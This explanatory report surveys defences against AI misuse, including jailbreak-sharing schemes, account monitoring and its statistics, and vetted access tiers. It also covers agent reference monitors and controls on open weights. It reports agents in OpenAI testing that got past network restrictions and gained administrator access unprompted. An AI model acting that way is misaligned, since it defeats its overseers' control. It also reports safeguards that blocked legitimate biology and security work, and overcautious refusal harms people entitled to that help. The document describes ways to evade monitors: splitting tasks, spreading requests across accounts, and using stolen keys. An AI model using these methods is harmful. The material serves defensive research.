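A jailbreak found on one model may also work on others, but each developer can fix it only if they know about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four of these, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accept reports only about the company's own systems. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and they conclude that AI is decades behind software in this respect. The person who finds a flaw usually has to notify each developer. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic asks anyone who discovers a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately.

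The leading US developers do have a private arrangement for sharing jailbreaks. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their safeguards.

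The update doesn't include the number of jailbreaks members shared or the number of repairs that followed, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement achieves. Sharing is also voluntary. The Forum plans to try sharing jailbreaks with companies outside its membership. SpaceXAI and Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Z.AI, are not currently members.

After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form meant to let an outsider send one report of an AI flaw to many organisations. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to the appropriate authorities instead, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other reporters fill in at least six fields and choose who should receive the report,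 which is in a standard format that recipients' software can process.

One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to the platform CERT/CC already uses for software. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice.

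FLARE-AI is at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it at its launch in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues also warn that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers. To reduce that risk, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks from vetted researchers all year, grade them by one set of rules, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund the rewards and have a limited period to fix each jailbreak before the finder could publish it. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

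CNAS proposes that US agencies do much of this work instead, including reproducing each jailbreak and testing it on models across the industry. A government body might get companies to respond more easily, but researchers and foreign developers may be less willing to send it their findings. An existing US programme, Gold Eagle, tries to coordinate responses to software flaws, not jailbreaks (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

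A clearinghouse could make one discovery useful to many companies, but each would still have to fix its own system. The developer of an open-weight model could improve its next release, and companies that host the current one could add a filter. Neither measure would change the copies people have already downloaded.

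## Monitoring how accounts use AI

Someone who gets past a chatbot's filters still leaves a record in the provider's logs. The provider can review those logs to find people using an unfixed jailbreak and close their accounts. It can also notice a harmful project in which no single request breaks a rule. However, each provider sees only the requests sent to its own service.

### From a log to a ban

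The provider records the text of each request, the model's answer, any tools the model used, the time and the account. A classifier scores the exchange, and a score too low to justify blocking the exchange can still count as evidence about the account.

The provider then combines the scores for each account over days or weeks. It might count the flags, keep the most suspicious messages for a closer look, or list what the customer has obtained that could contribute to an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the model has refused, and for sudden changes in what a user wants. One refused request could be a misunderstanding, but twenty rewordings of it suggest the person is searching for a jailbreak.

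When an account looks suspicious enough, a human reviews the case, because most automated alarms are false when misuse is rare. The reviewer reads the account's exchanges together and may find an innocent explanation, such as a security firm testing a client's network. If there is none, the provider can warn the customer, restrict or ban the account, and report serious cases to the authorities. It can also use the reviewer's findings to improve its classifiers.

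### Why a history tells more than one request

Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a weak flag is 30 times likelier for a malicious user than for anyone else. One flag multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 30, which raises the chance from 0.001% to about 0.03%. If the flags are independent, three of them multiply the odds by 30³, or 27,000:

odds = (1 / 99,999) × 27,000 ≈ 0.27

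chance = 0.27 / (1 + 0.27) ≈ 21%

The table applies this to a provider with ten million users, 100 of whom are malicious. Each check flags 60% of malicious users and 2% of the others, which gives the ratio of 30.

| Checks that all flag the account | Malicious users | Harmless users | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | about 200,000 | 0.03% |
| Two | 36 | about 4,000 | 0.9% |
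| Three | about 22 | about 80 | 21% |

A provider can carefully review 100 accounts, but not 200,000. If it reviews only the accounts with three flags, it misses 78 of the 100 malicious users. About four in five of the accounts it reviews belong to harmless people, so three flags justify a review but not an automatic ban.

Assuming that the flags are independent is optimistic, because a security professional whose work sets off one check will probably set off the others for the same innocent reason. If, among users who already had one flag, malicious users were only three times as likely as innocent ones to get each of the next two, the chance that a user with three flags is malicious would be about 0.3% instead of 21%. Further flags therefore help most when they come from different kinds of evidence.

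### Redwood Research's case for monitoring

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse without a jailbreak-proof model. The essay, written in the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, assumes that a small group of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers from a model to build a biological weapon, while the provider would have to catch them only once.

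In Redwood's plan, the developer removes biology data from its general model and offers a separate biology model to customers who have proved their identity. Several different classifiers monitor that model. Some receive only part of each exchange, which makes it harder to find one jailbreak that gets past them all. Experts read the most suspicious exchanges. The developer bans anyone who tries to jailbreak the model or get help with a weapon, and refers the weapons cases to the FBI.

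In Redwood's example of the plan, the person needs 100 queries, the experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries, and each harmful query has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance of catching the person before they finish is then 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. So a classifier that misses 95% of harmful queries, which would be almost useless as a filter, can be enough to catch someone who has to send many of them.

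The result depends heavily on how many queries a person needs. At the same 5%, the provider would catch 79% of people who needed 30 queries and 23% of those who needed five. Redwood doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that its argument may depend on this point.

The risk also depends on how many people try. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 70%. To address this, Redwood proposes that the company be required to shut the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

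The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. If one jailbreak fools the monitoring every time, a person who makes a hundred queries is no more likely to be caught than a person who makes one. Redwood accepts that its plan would fail in that case, but hopes that bans will leave attackers too few attempts to find such a jailbreak. It proposes a test before launch in which a red team of biology and AI experts tries to make about 50 varied harmful queries. To pass, the monitoring must be almost certain to catch them.

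Redwood is less worried about cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so it expects AI mainly to make their work cheaper. It suggests a provider might let through as many as 100,000 harmful queries and still keep damage under $100 million. Recent cases suggest that estimate is too optimistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual operators who used AI agents to attack dozens of victims in parallel, with some breaches taking only two or three hours.

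The plan also works only if an expert can recognise a harmful query by reading it. Someone who divides the work into harmless-looking parts may never send a query that looks harmful.

### Dividing a harmful task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early experiment that split malicious tasks between two models. The researchers gave the difficult but harmless part of each task to a capable closed model that refused malicious requests, and the malicious part to a weaker open-weight model that complied.

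One set of 300 tasks called for programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with Opus. Another language model judged the results, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models are now old, but monitoring is still difficult for the same reason: the closed model's provider would have found only ordinary programming requests in its logs.

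In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a misuser would need a strong model to answer. They kept a question only if well-guarded models refused it, weak models got it wrong, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on the answer. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed. When asked these directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. The best jailbreak raised accuracy to 19%, and dividing the questions into parts raised it to 51%.

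Dividing had no such advantage on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it scored 66% and the best jailbreak scored 67%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses, and answering a biology question is far from making a weapon.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of delivering a task, divided into parts, to nine models. The two tasks were producing a phishing kit and planning an incendiary device. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the components. The success rate was 19% when all the parts arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one by one in a conversation, and 37% when each went to a new session. Dividing the task made little difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

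### Monitors that look beyond one request

Divided tasks are hard to detect with filters that judge each message separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

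The researchers then built a monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history helps more when the judge can reason about it. Even with Llama 3 70B, the monitor produced many more false positives when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's messages.

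Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each message looks. Experts first list the components of each attack. After each session, a language model identifies which components the answers supplied, and Magnet adds them to that user's record. Harmless sessions don't change the record, and Magnet never removes components from it. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a set fraction of any one attack's components.

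In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that checked each session separately. A monitor that judged the 20 most suspicious messages together caught 72.0%. Isak and Dressman also tried to crowd the evidence out of the material both monitors examined. At the highest level of crowding they tested, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the other monitor caught 43%. But Magnet can detect only attacks whose components someone has listed, and the test assumed each attacker used one account.

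A monitor can reread a single conversation from the start each time a new message arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed monitors of this kind in 2025. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested several of them alongside other designs on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They also recorded whether a monitor's first flag was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

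| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| All messages so far, taken together | 96% | 17% |
| User and tool messages so far (a 2025 design by Chen and colleagues) | 94% | 14% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of all messages so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

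In these results, each monitor could wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a large provider could review. Reading the whole conversation clearly improves detection, but most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag does little damage and may help if it only adds to an account's record, but it can interrupt legitimate work if it automatically stops the agent.

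Many monitors also flagged harmful requests that the agent refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because no harm followed. A provider that wants to identify malicious customers might find them useful, since a refused request is still evidence about the person who made it.

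Someone misusing AI can also spread the work over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated this with hard cybersecurity exercises. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only a fragment of an exercise. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

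One monitor links accounts that make similar requests. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model analyzes them together to classify whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slower step.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% of attacks at a similar false positive rate. At a hundred to one, the monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one caught 55%, and each wrongly blocked about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The researchers found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic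 than in these tests.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found ways to delay detection, which led to improvements. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse versions of the same jailbreak when they change accounts. Opening a new account with the same company therefore doesn't give an attacker a completely fresh start.

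### What providers' threat reports show

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets worldwide. Brown and colleagues (2026) recount that the attackers' software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that a provider can reconstruct a divided task from its own logs, although Anthropic did so only after the attackers had begun working on their targets.

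Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, had since adopted this way of working. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In the cyber cases, Anthropic stopped the activity on its service, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

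Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The activity appeared under the key owners' names. Stolen keys weaken account monitoring because the attacker's requests are mixed with a legitimate customer's traffic, and because a ban blocks the victim of the theft while the attacker moves on to another key.

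People can spread activity just as thinly across fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 such accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. The aim was commercial, but a well-funded group planning an attack could spread its requests the same way.

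Attackers also combine different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to do this. One influence operation, probably of Russian origin, returned after OpenAI had disrupted it. It used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. In Anthropic's 2026 report, the French-speaking activist had AI agents check findings from different AI models, and another group stole keys for several providers from a single AI company.

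OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later used it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to those reports, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own machines. OpenAI learned a great deal from the account before banning it, but neither the refusal nor the monitoring prevented the campaign.

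Threat reports can't show how well monitoring works overall, because they describe only people a provider caught. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

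### Combining signals from several providers

In the earlier example, three independent flags at one provider raised the chance that a user was malicious to about 21%. If the same person sets off one flag at each of three providers, the combined evidence is the same, but each provider knows only about its own flag. Each would put the chance at about 0.03% and have no reason to look further.

To combine the flags, the companies would first have to recognise that three accounts belong to one person. Email addresses are poor evidence because anyone can open a new one. Isak and Dressman suggest signals that are harder to change between accounts, such as payment cards, internet addresses, login tokens and device characteristics. Identity checks would link accounts more reliably. None of these methods works well with stolen keys, because the account details belong to the victim.

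The companies would also have to know how strongly each other's flags indicate malicious use. One provider's flag might be 30 times as likely for a malicious user as for other users, and another's only twice as likely. Three flags of the weaker kind would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by only eight, leaving the chance below 0.01%. Providers would therefore need to test their classifiers on the same examples before combining the results.

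Legal protection matters because providers would be sharing suspicions about customers who are mostly innocent, and a customer who lost access to several services over a mistake might sue. US law protects banks from such lawsuits, under certain conditions, when they share information about customers they suspect of money laundering. AI companies would want similar protection, and customers would need a way to see and challenge what the companies had shared.

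Monitoring raises privacy problems even within one company. Redwood argues that people should not expect their queries to powerful models to be private, much as they accept that a contractor reads the emails they send it. Sharing users' information with the company's competitors intrudes much further on their privacy. To reveal less, providers could exchange coded versions of card numbers or device details, along with a score, but no messages. A reviewer would then have little to read and couldn't tell a security firm from a criminal without asking each provider for the conversations.

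The monitor in Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper links requests by their meaning. This method could in principle work across companies without a shared identifier, but the companies would have to pool embeddings of their customers' messages, and possibly the messages themselves. That would expose far more about innocent users than sharing a list of suspicious payment cards.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies would be exchanging information about their customers, and an agreement to refuse service to the same people could look like a boycott. The companies would probably need assurance from the authorities that an exchange limited to misuse is lawful. An independent body could hold the data and return only a warning, so no company would learn who its rivals' customers were.

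Existing arrangements are more modest. Anthropic publishes technical traces of attacks, such as internet addresses and domain names, which other companies can compare with their own records. OpenAI says it works with industry peers and the authorities against scams. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing jailbreaks also covers information about threats. Companies also get information from outside the industry. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

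Once somebody has identified an attacker, exchanges of this kind let other providers search their logs for the same addresses and ban the accounts they find. The exchanges don't help with the three weak flags, because no provider would have opened an investigation, so none would have anything to share.

Even if providers shared all their records, they would miss work done with an open-weight model on a private computer, because the model sends no log to anyone. Redwood says its approach does nothing about such models. Someone who can do all of the work locally produces no flags for providers to combine. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the open-weight model did the malicious part of the task, so the providers' combined records would have held only the harmless part.

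## Controls on who gets access and what they can reach

Monitoring starts once a customer is using a model. A provider can also decide beforehand who may use the model's most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do for cybersecurity. Attackers and security staff ask many of the same questions, so an identity check gives the provider evidence that is often missing from the question itself.

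### From application to withdrawal

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. As with version 5, the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers have to apply for access to Mythos, but the two cost the same. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

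Suppose a bank's security team, which attacks the bank's own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, wants to use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an administrator applies for the whole bank, proves their own identity with a government-issued document, and gives the bank's legal name, address and registration number.

The bank then has to show that its purpose is legitimate. It provides proof of its security programme, names the team's leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. It attests to its precautions, including background checks and replacing API keys at least every seven days to limit how long a stolen key is useful.

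Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its reviews. If it approves the bank, an administrator can give access to at most 75 people. Anthropic loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for them but leaves the biology ones in place. Its rules still forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every tier.

Monitoring continues after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can restrict or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

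OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
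| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing code that exploits flaws |

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key. The identity-checking company Persona first verifies a business, and OpenAI then decides whether the business is suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

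Access tiers vary greatly in how much they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers can use only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

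Blue made little difference on this test because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model's training still leads it to refuse most such requests. The test didn't measure the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate version of the model to refuse less and do better at certain tasks. That version did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter, so a higher completion rate doesn't always mean better work.

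OpenAI has since limited what Blue customers can do with its newest models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, they get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red customers get fewer refusals.

### Errors and exclusions

These schemes exist partly because safeguards for the general public block a lot of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

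Biologists have had a similar problem, because Fable 5 launched with safeguards that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a new classifier had reduced these diversions by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

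Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted security work, and OpenAI tells its own approved users to contact support if a clearly defensive request fails.

The entry rules also exclude some skilled people. A researcher who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can apply to Anthropic only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. Firms that work for clients need Anthropic's separate approval for each service, and OpenAI forbids using Daybreak for customers, though it has another programme for partners. A bank with its own security team may therefore get help sooner than a small business that relies on a contractor.

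Neither company's guide to its scheme gives figures for how many legitimate applicants it rejects or how many approved customers misuse their access. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the others. The checks then admit one malicious applicant and reject about 500 legitimate ones. Stricter checks could keep out only one more misuser and would probably reject many more legitimate applicants, but that could still be worthwhile if a single misuser could do enormous damage.

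Like other model-bound safeguards, vetting protects the public only while the restricted model is well ahead of those that anyone can use.

### Checks that could cover many models

A shared credential could let a security researcher prove their identity once. A professional body might issue a digitally signed statement of who they are, where they work and what kind of testing they do. Any provider could verify the signature, and if the body revoked the credential, every provider would know. Anthropic already accepts some evidence from outside bodies, such as testing accreditations.

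In late 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own application process. Anthropic's approval doesn't carry over even between accounts owned by the same company. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about a programme to secure critical software, suggests that an independent body could eventually take over large joint cybersecurity projects, but it doesn't propose a credential.

A credential would mostly help legitimate users, who could avoid applying repeatedly. Misusers don't need one to run an open-weight model. If the issuing body approved a misuser by mistake, that person would gain access to several companies' restricted models at once.

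Customer checks by cloud companies would reach further, because they could apply to anyone running any model on rented computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and to report some large AI training runs. The rule was still a proposal a year later.

Cloud companies also sell access to closed models, but the developers still decide who gets the restricted versions. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud would offer both Daybreak tiers, though customers need OpenAI's approval to use them. Anthropic's scheme is available on Amazon's Bedrock service only to organisations with an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review automated safety flags.

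A cloud company can see more of what a customer is doing when it runs a model as a service than when it rents out a machine. When it runs the model, prompts and answers pass through its software, so it can filter them and, if its contracts allow, store them. When it rents out a machine, it knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. From this it can rarely tell whether the customer is running a shop's chatbot or planning a break-in. Customers can also encrypt their traffic, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it, can hide the work from the cloud company.

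Large bills could help a cloud company notice someone training a frontier model, but removing a model's refusals costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A customer check can't detect this change, though it may give investigators a name if they trace an attack to a rented machine.

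Sites that host model files could also set conditions on downloads. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access, but anyone who gets a copy can pass it on. Licences are hard to enforce too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, a use their licence forbids. The paper found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to release openly.

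European law places some duties on developers, but Gomes identifies a gap in the rules on modified models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant.

Since 2022, the US has used export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder to train or run large models there, whoever developed them. Despite these limits, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable open-weight model in January 2025, and one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips before US prosecutors broke it up. Chip controls also don't stop misuse by someone who has an ordinary computer or is in a country that can buy the chips freely. In June 2026, the US applied export controls directly to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but such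 an order can cut off access only while the developer holds the weights.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

Because so few controls work after release, some researchers want developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may hide risks instead of reducing them.

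The argument starts from the unequal distribution of computing power. The US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the GPUs that large models need. Organisations elsewhere must often either run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign company. If they can no longer run these models, Gomes expects some to become more dependent on foreign clouds and others to turn to unofficial copies or loosely regulated providers, with little oversight.

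The evidence for this is indirect. Besides chip smuggling, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their organisations' employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but a restriction can still reduce misuse overall even if some people evade it. Employees who use a banned chatbot for work are also a poor guide to how criminals would respond.

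Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can weaken the safety training of closed models. The ten-example experiment worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models are not safe by default. However, OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload, block harmful ones and close accounts, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips as an alternative to restriction. A chip could produce a verifiable record of its work and limit large jobs that lack one. An international body, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Like other hardware-based monitoring, these controls could cover any model, but only on chips that have them. A limit on large jobs would also miss the small models that people run at home. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the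 need to protect civil liberties.

Özcan and colleagues argue for tiered release, in which developers publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks enough. They value open models for research and for giving more people access to powerful tools. But a release can't be undone, so waiting for proof of harm could mean learning of a danger too late. They also oppose treating all open models alike. Some of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and a strict rule for the largest needn't affect the smallest.

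Tiered release works only if every developer with a comparable model takes part. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The two proposals could be combined. Gomes objects mainly to restrictions that leave people without a supervised alternative, and Özcan and colleagues would restrict only models that haven't been shown to be safe. A developer could keep such a model closed and still offer supervised access to institutions in countries with little computing power.

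It is harder to say whether enough developers would hold back for long enough to matter. The case for restriction is strongest when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. Once people can download an equivalent, the burden of restriction falls mostly on legitimate users.

### Limits on what an agent may touch

Access controls can also apply to the AI system itself. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read and pay invoices, and a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to transfer money to their own account. The company could train the model to ignore such instructions, but attackers keep finding ways around that training. The company could also use access controls to make the transfer impossible, regardless of the model's output.

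*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that companies need the second kind of protection. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can only request an action. A separate program, called a reference monitor, intercepts the request, checks it against a written policy, and allows or rejects it. In the example, the policy might allow payments only to accounts on an approved list.

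The monitor works only if every route to the protected resource passes through it and the agent cannot alter it or its policy. The agent should also start with only the permissions its task requires. For instance, an agent that pays invoices does not need access to staff medical records.

Some harmful actions consist of steps that are each permitted. An agent may need to read customer records for one task and send emails for another, but it shouldn't email the records to a stranger. Information flow control deals with this by labelling data by source and checking the labels before data leaves the system. Labels are difficult to track through a language model because anything it reads can affect any part of its output. The safe approach is to give each output the labels of all the inputs, but soon almost everything has every label and the agent can do very little.

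Writing the policy is also difficult. A list of approved accounts is exact, but a rule against sharing "sensitive" data depends on meaning and context, as many rules for text filters do. An agent's tasks vary, so a fixed policy may be too strict for some and too loose for others. A company could have a language model write a new policy for each task, but then it couldn't be sure the policy was right.

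The position paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that each violated at least one established security principle. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets from a developer's machine through a command that didn't require human approval, although similar commands did. Because the analysis was done after the fact, it shows where a monitor could have helped but not how often a working one would succeed.

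A serious objection to these controls is that capable agents may break out of them. During OpenAI's internal training and testing, agents with some safeguards switched off used a shared service to get around their network restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. The position paper attributes this to incomplete controls, because the restrictions didn't cover what the shared service could do for the agents. That is reasonable, but large systems contain many shared services, and a company may not find every gap before its agents do.

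An advantage of an explicit policy over retraining a model is that, if the monitor works correctly, removing an action from the permitted list can't make a previously forbidden action possible. Retraining a model to refuse one request can change its answers to others.

The company can replace the model behind its agent and keep the same monitor, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's developer. The protection is portable but not fully model-independent, because it applies only to agents that someone has placed behind a monitor. The position paper assumes that whoever sets the policy is honest and that the attacker can only influence what the agent reads. Someone who runs an agent in order to misuse it sets the policy themselves or does without one.

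In the invoice example, the company's monitor stops its agent from paying the fraudster, but it does nothing if the fraudster uses an unrestricted agent to attack the company's server directly.

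## Checks outside the AI system

Someone with an unrestricted model still has to act outside it to do most kinds of harm. They may need to buy materials, get an email delivered, receive a payment or break into a server. The companies that sell those materials or run those systems can look for signs of harm whatever model the person used. DNA suppliers are the clearest example, because someone building a biological weapon may need DNA that few laboratories can make themselves.

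### How a supplier screens a DNA order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it online. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four nucleotides that make up DNA, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

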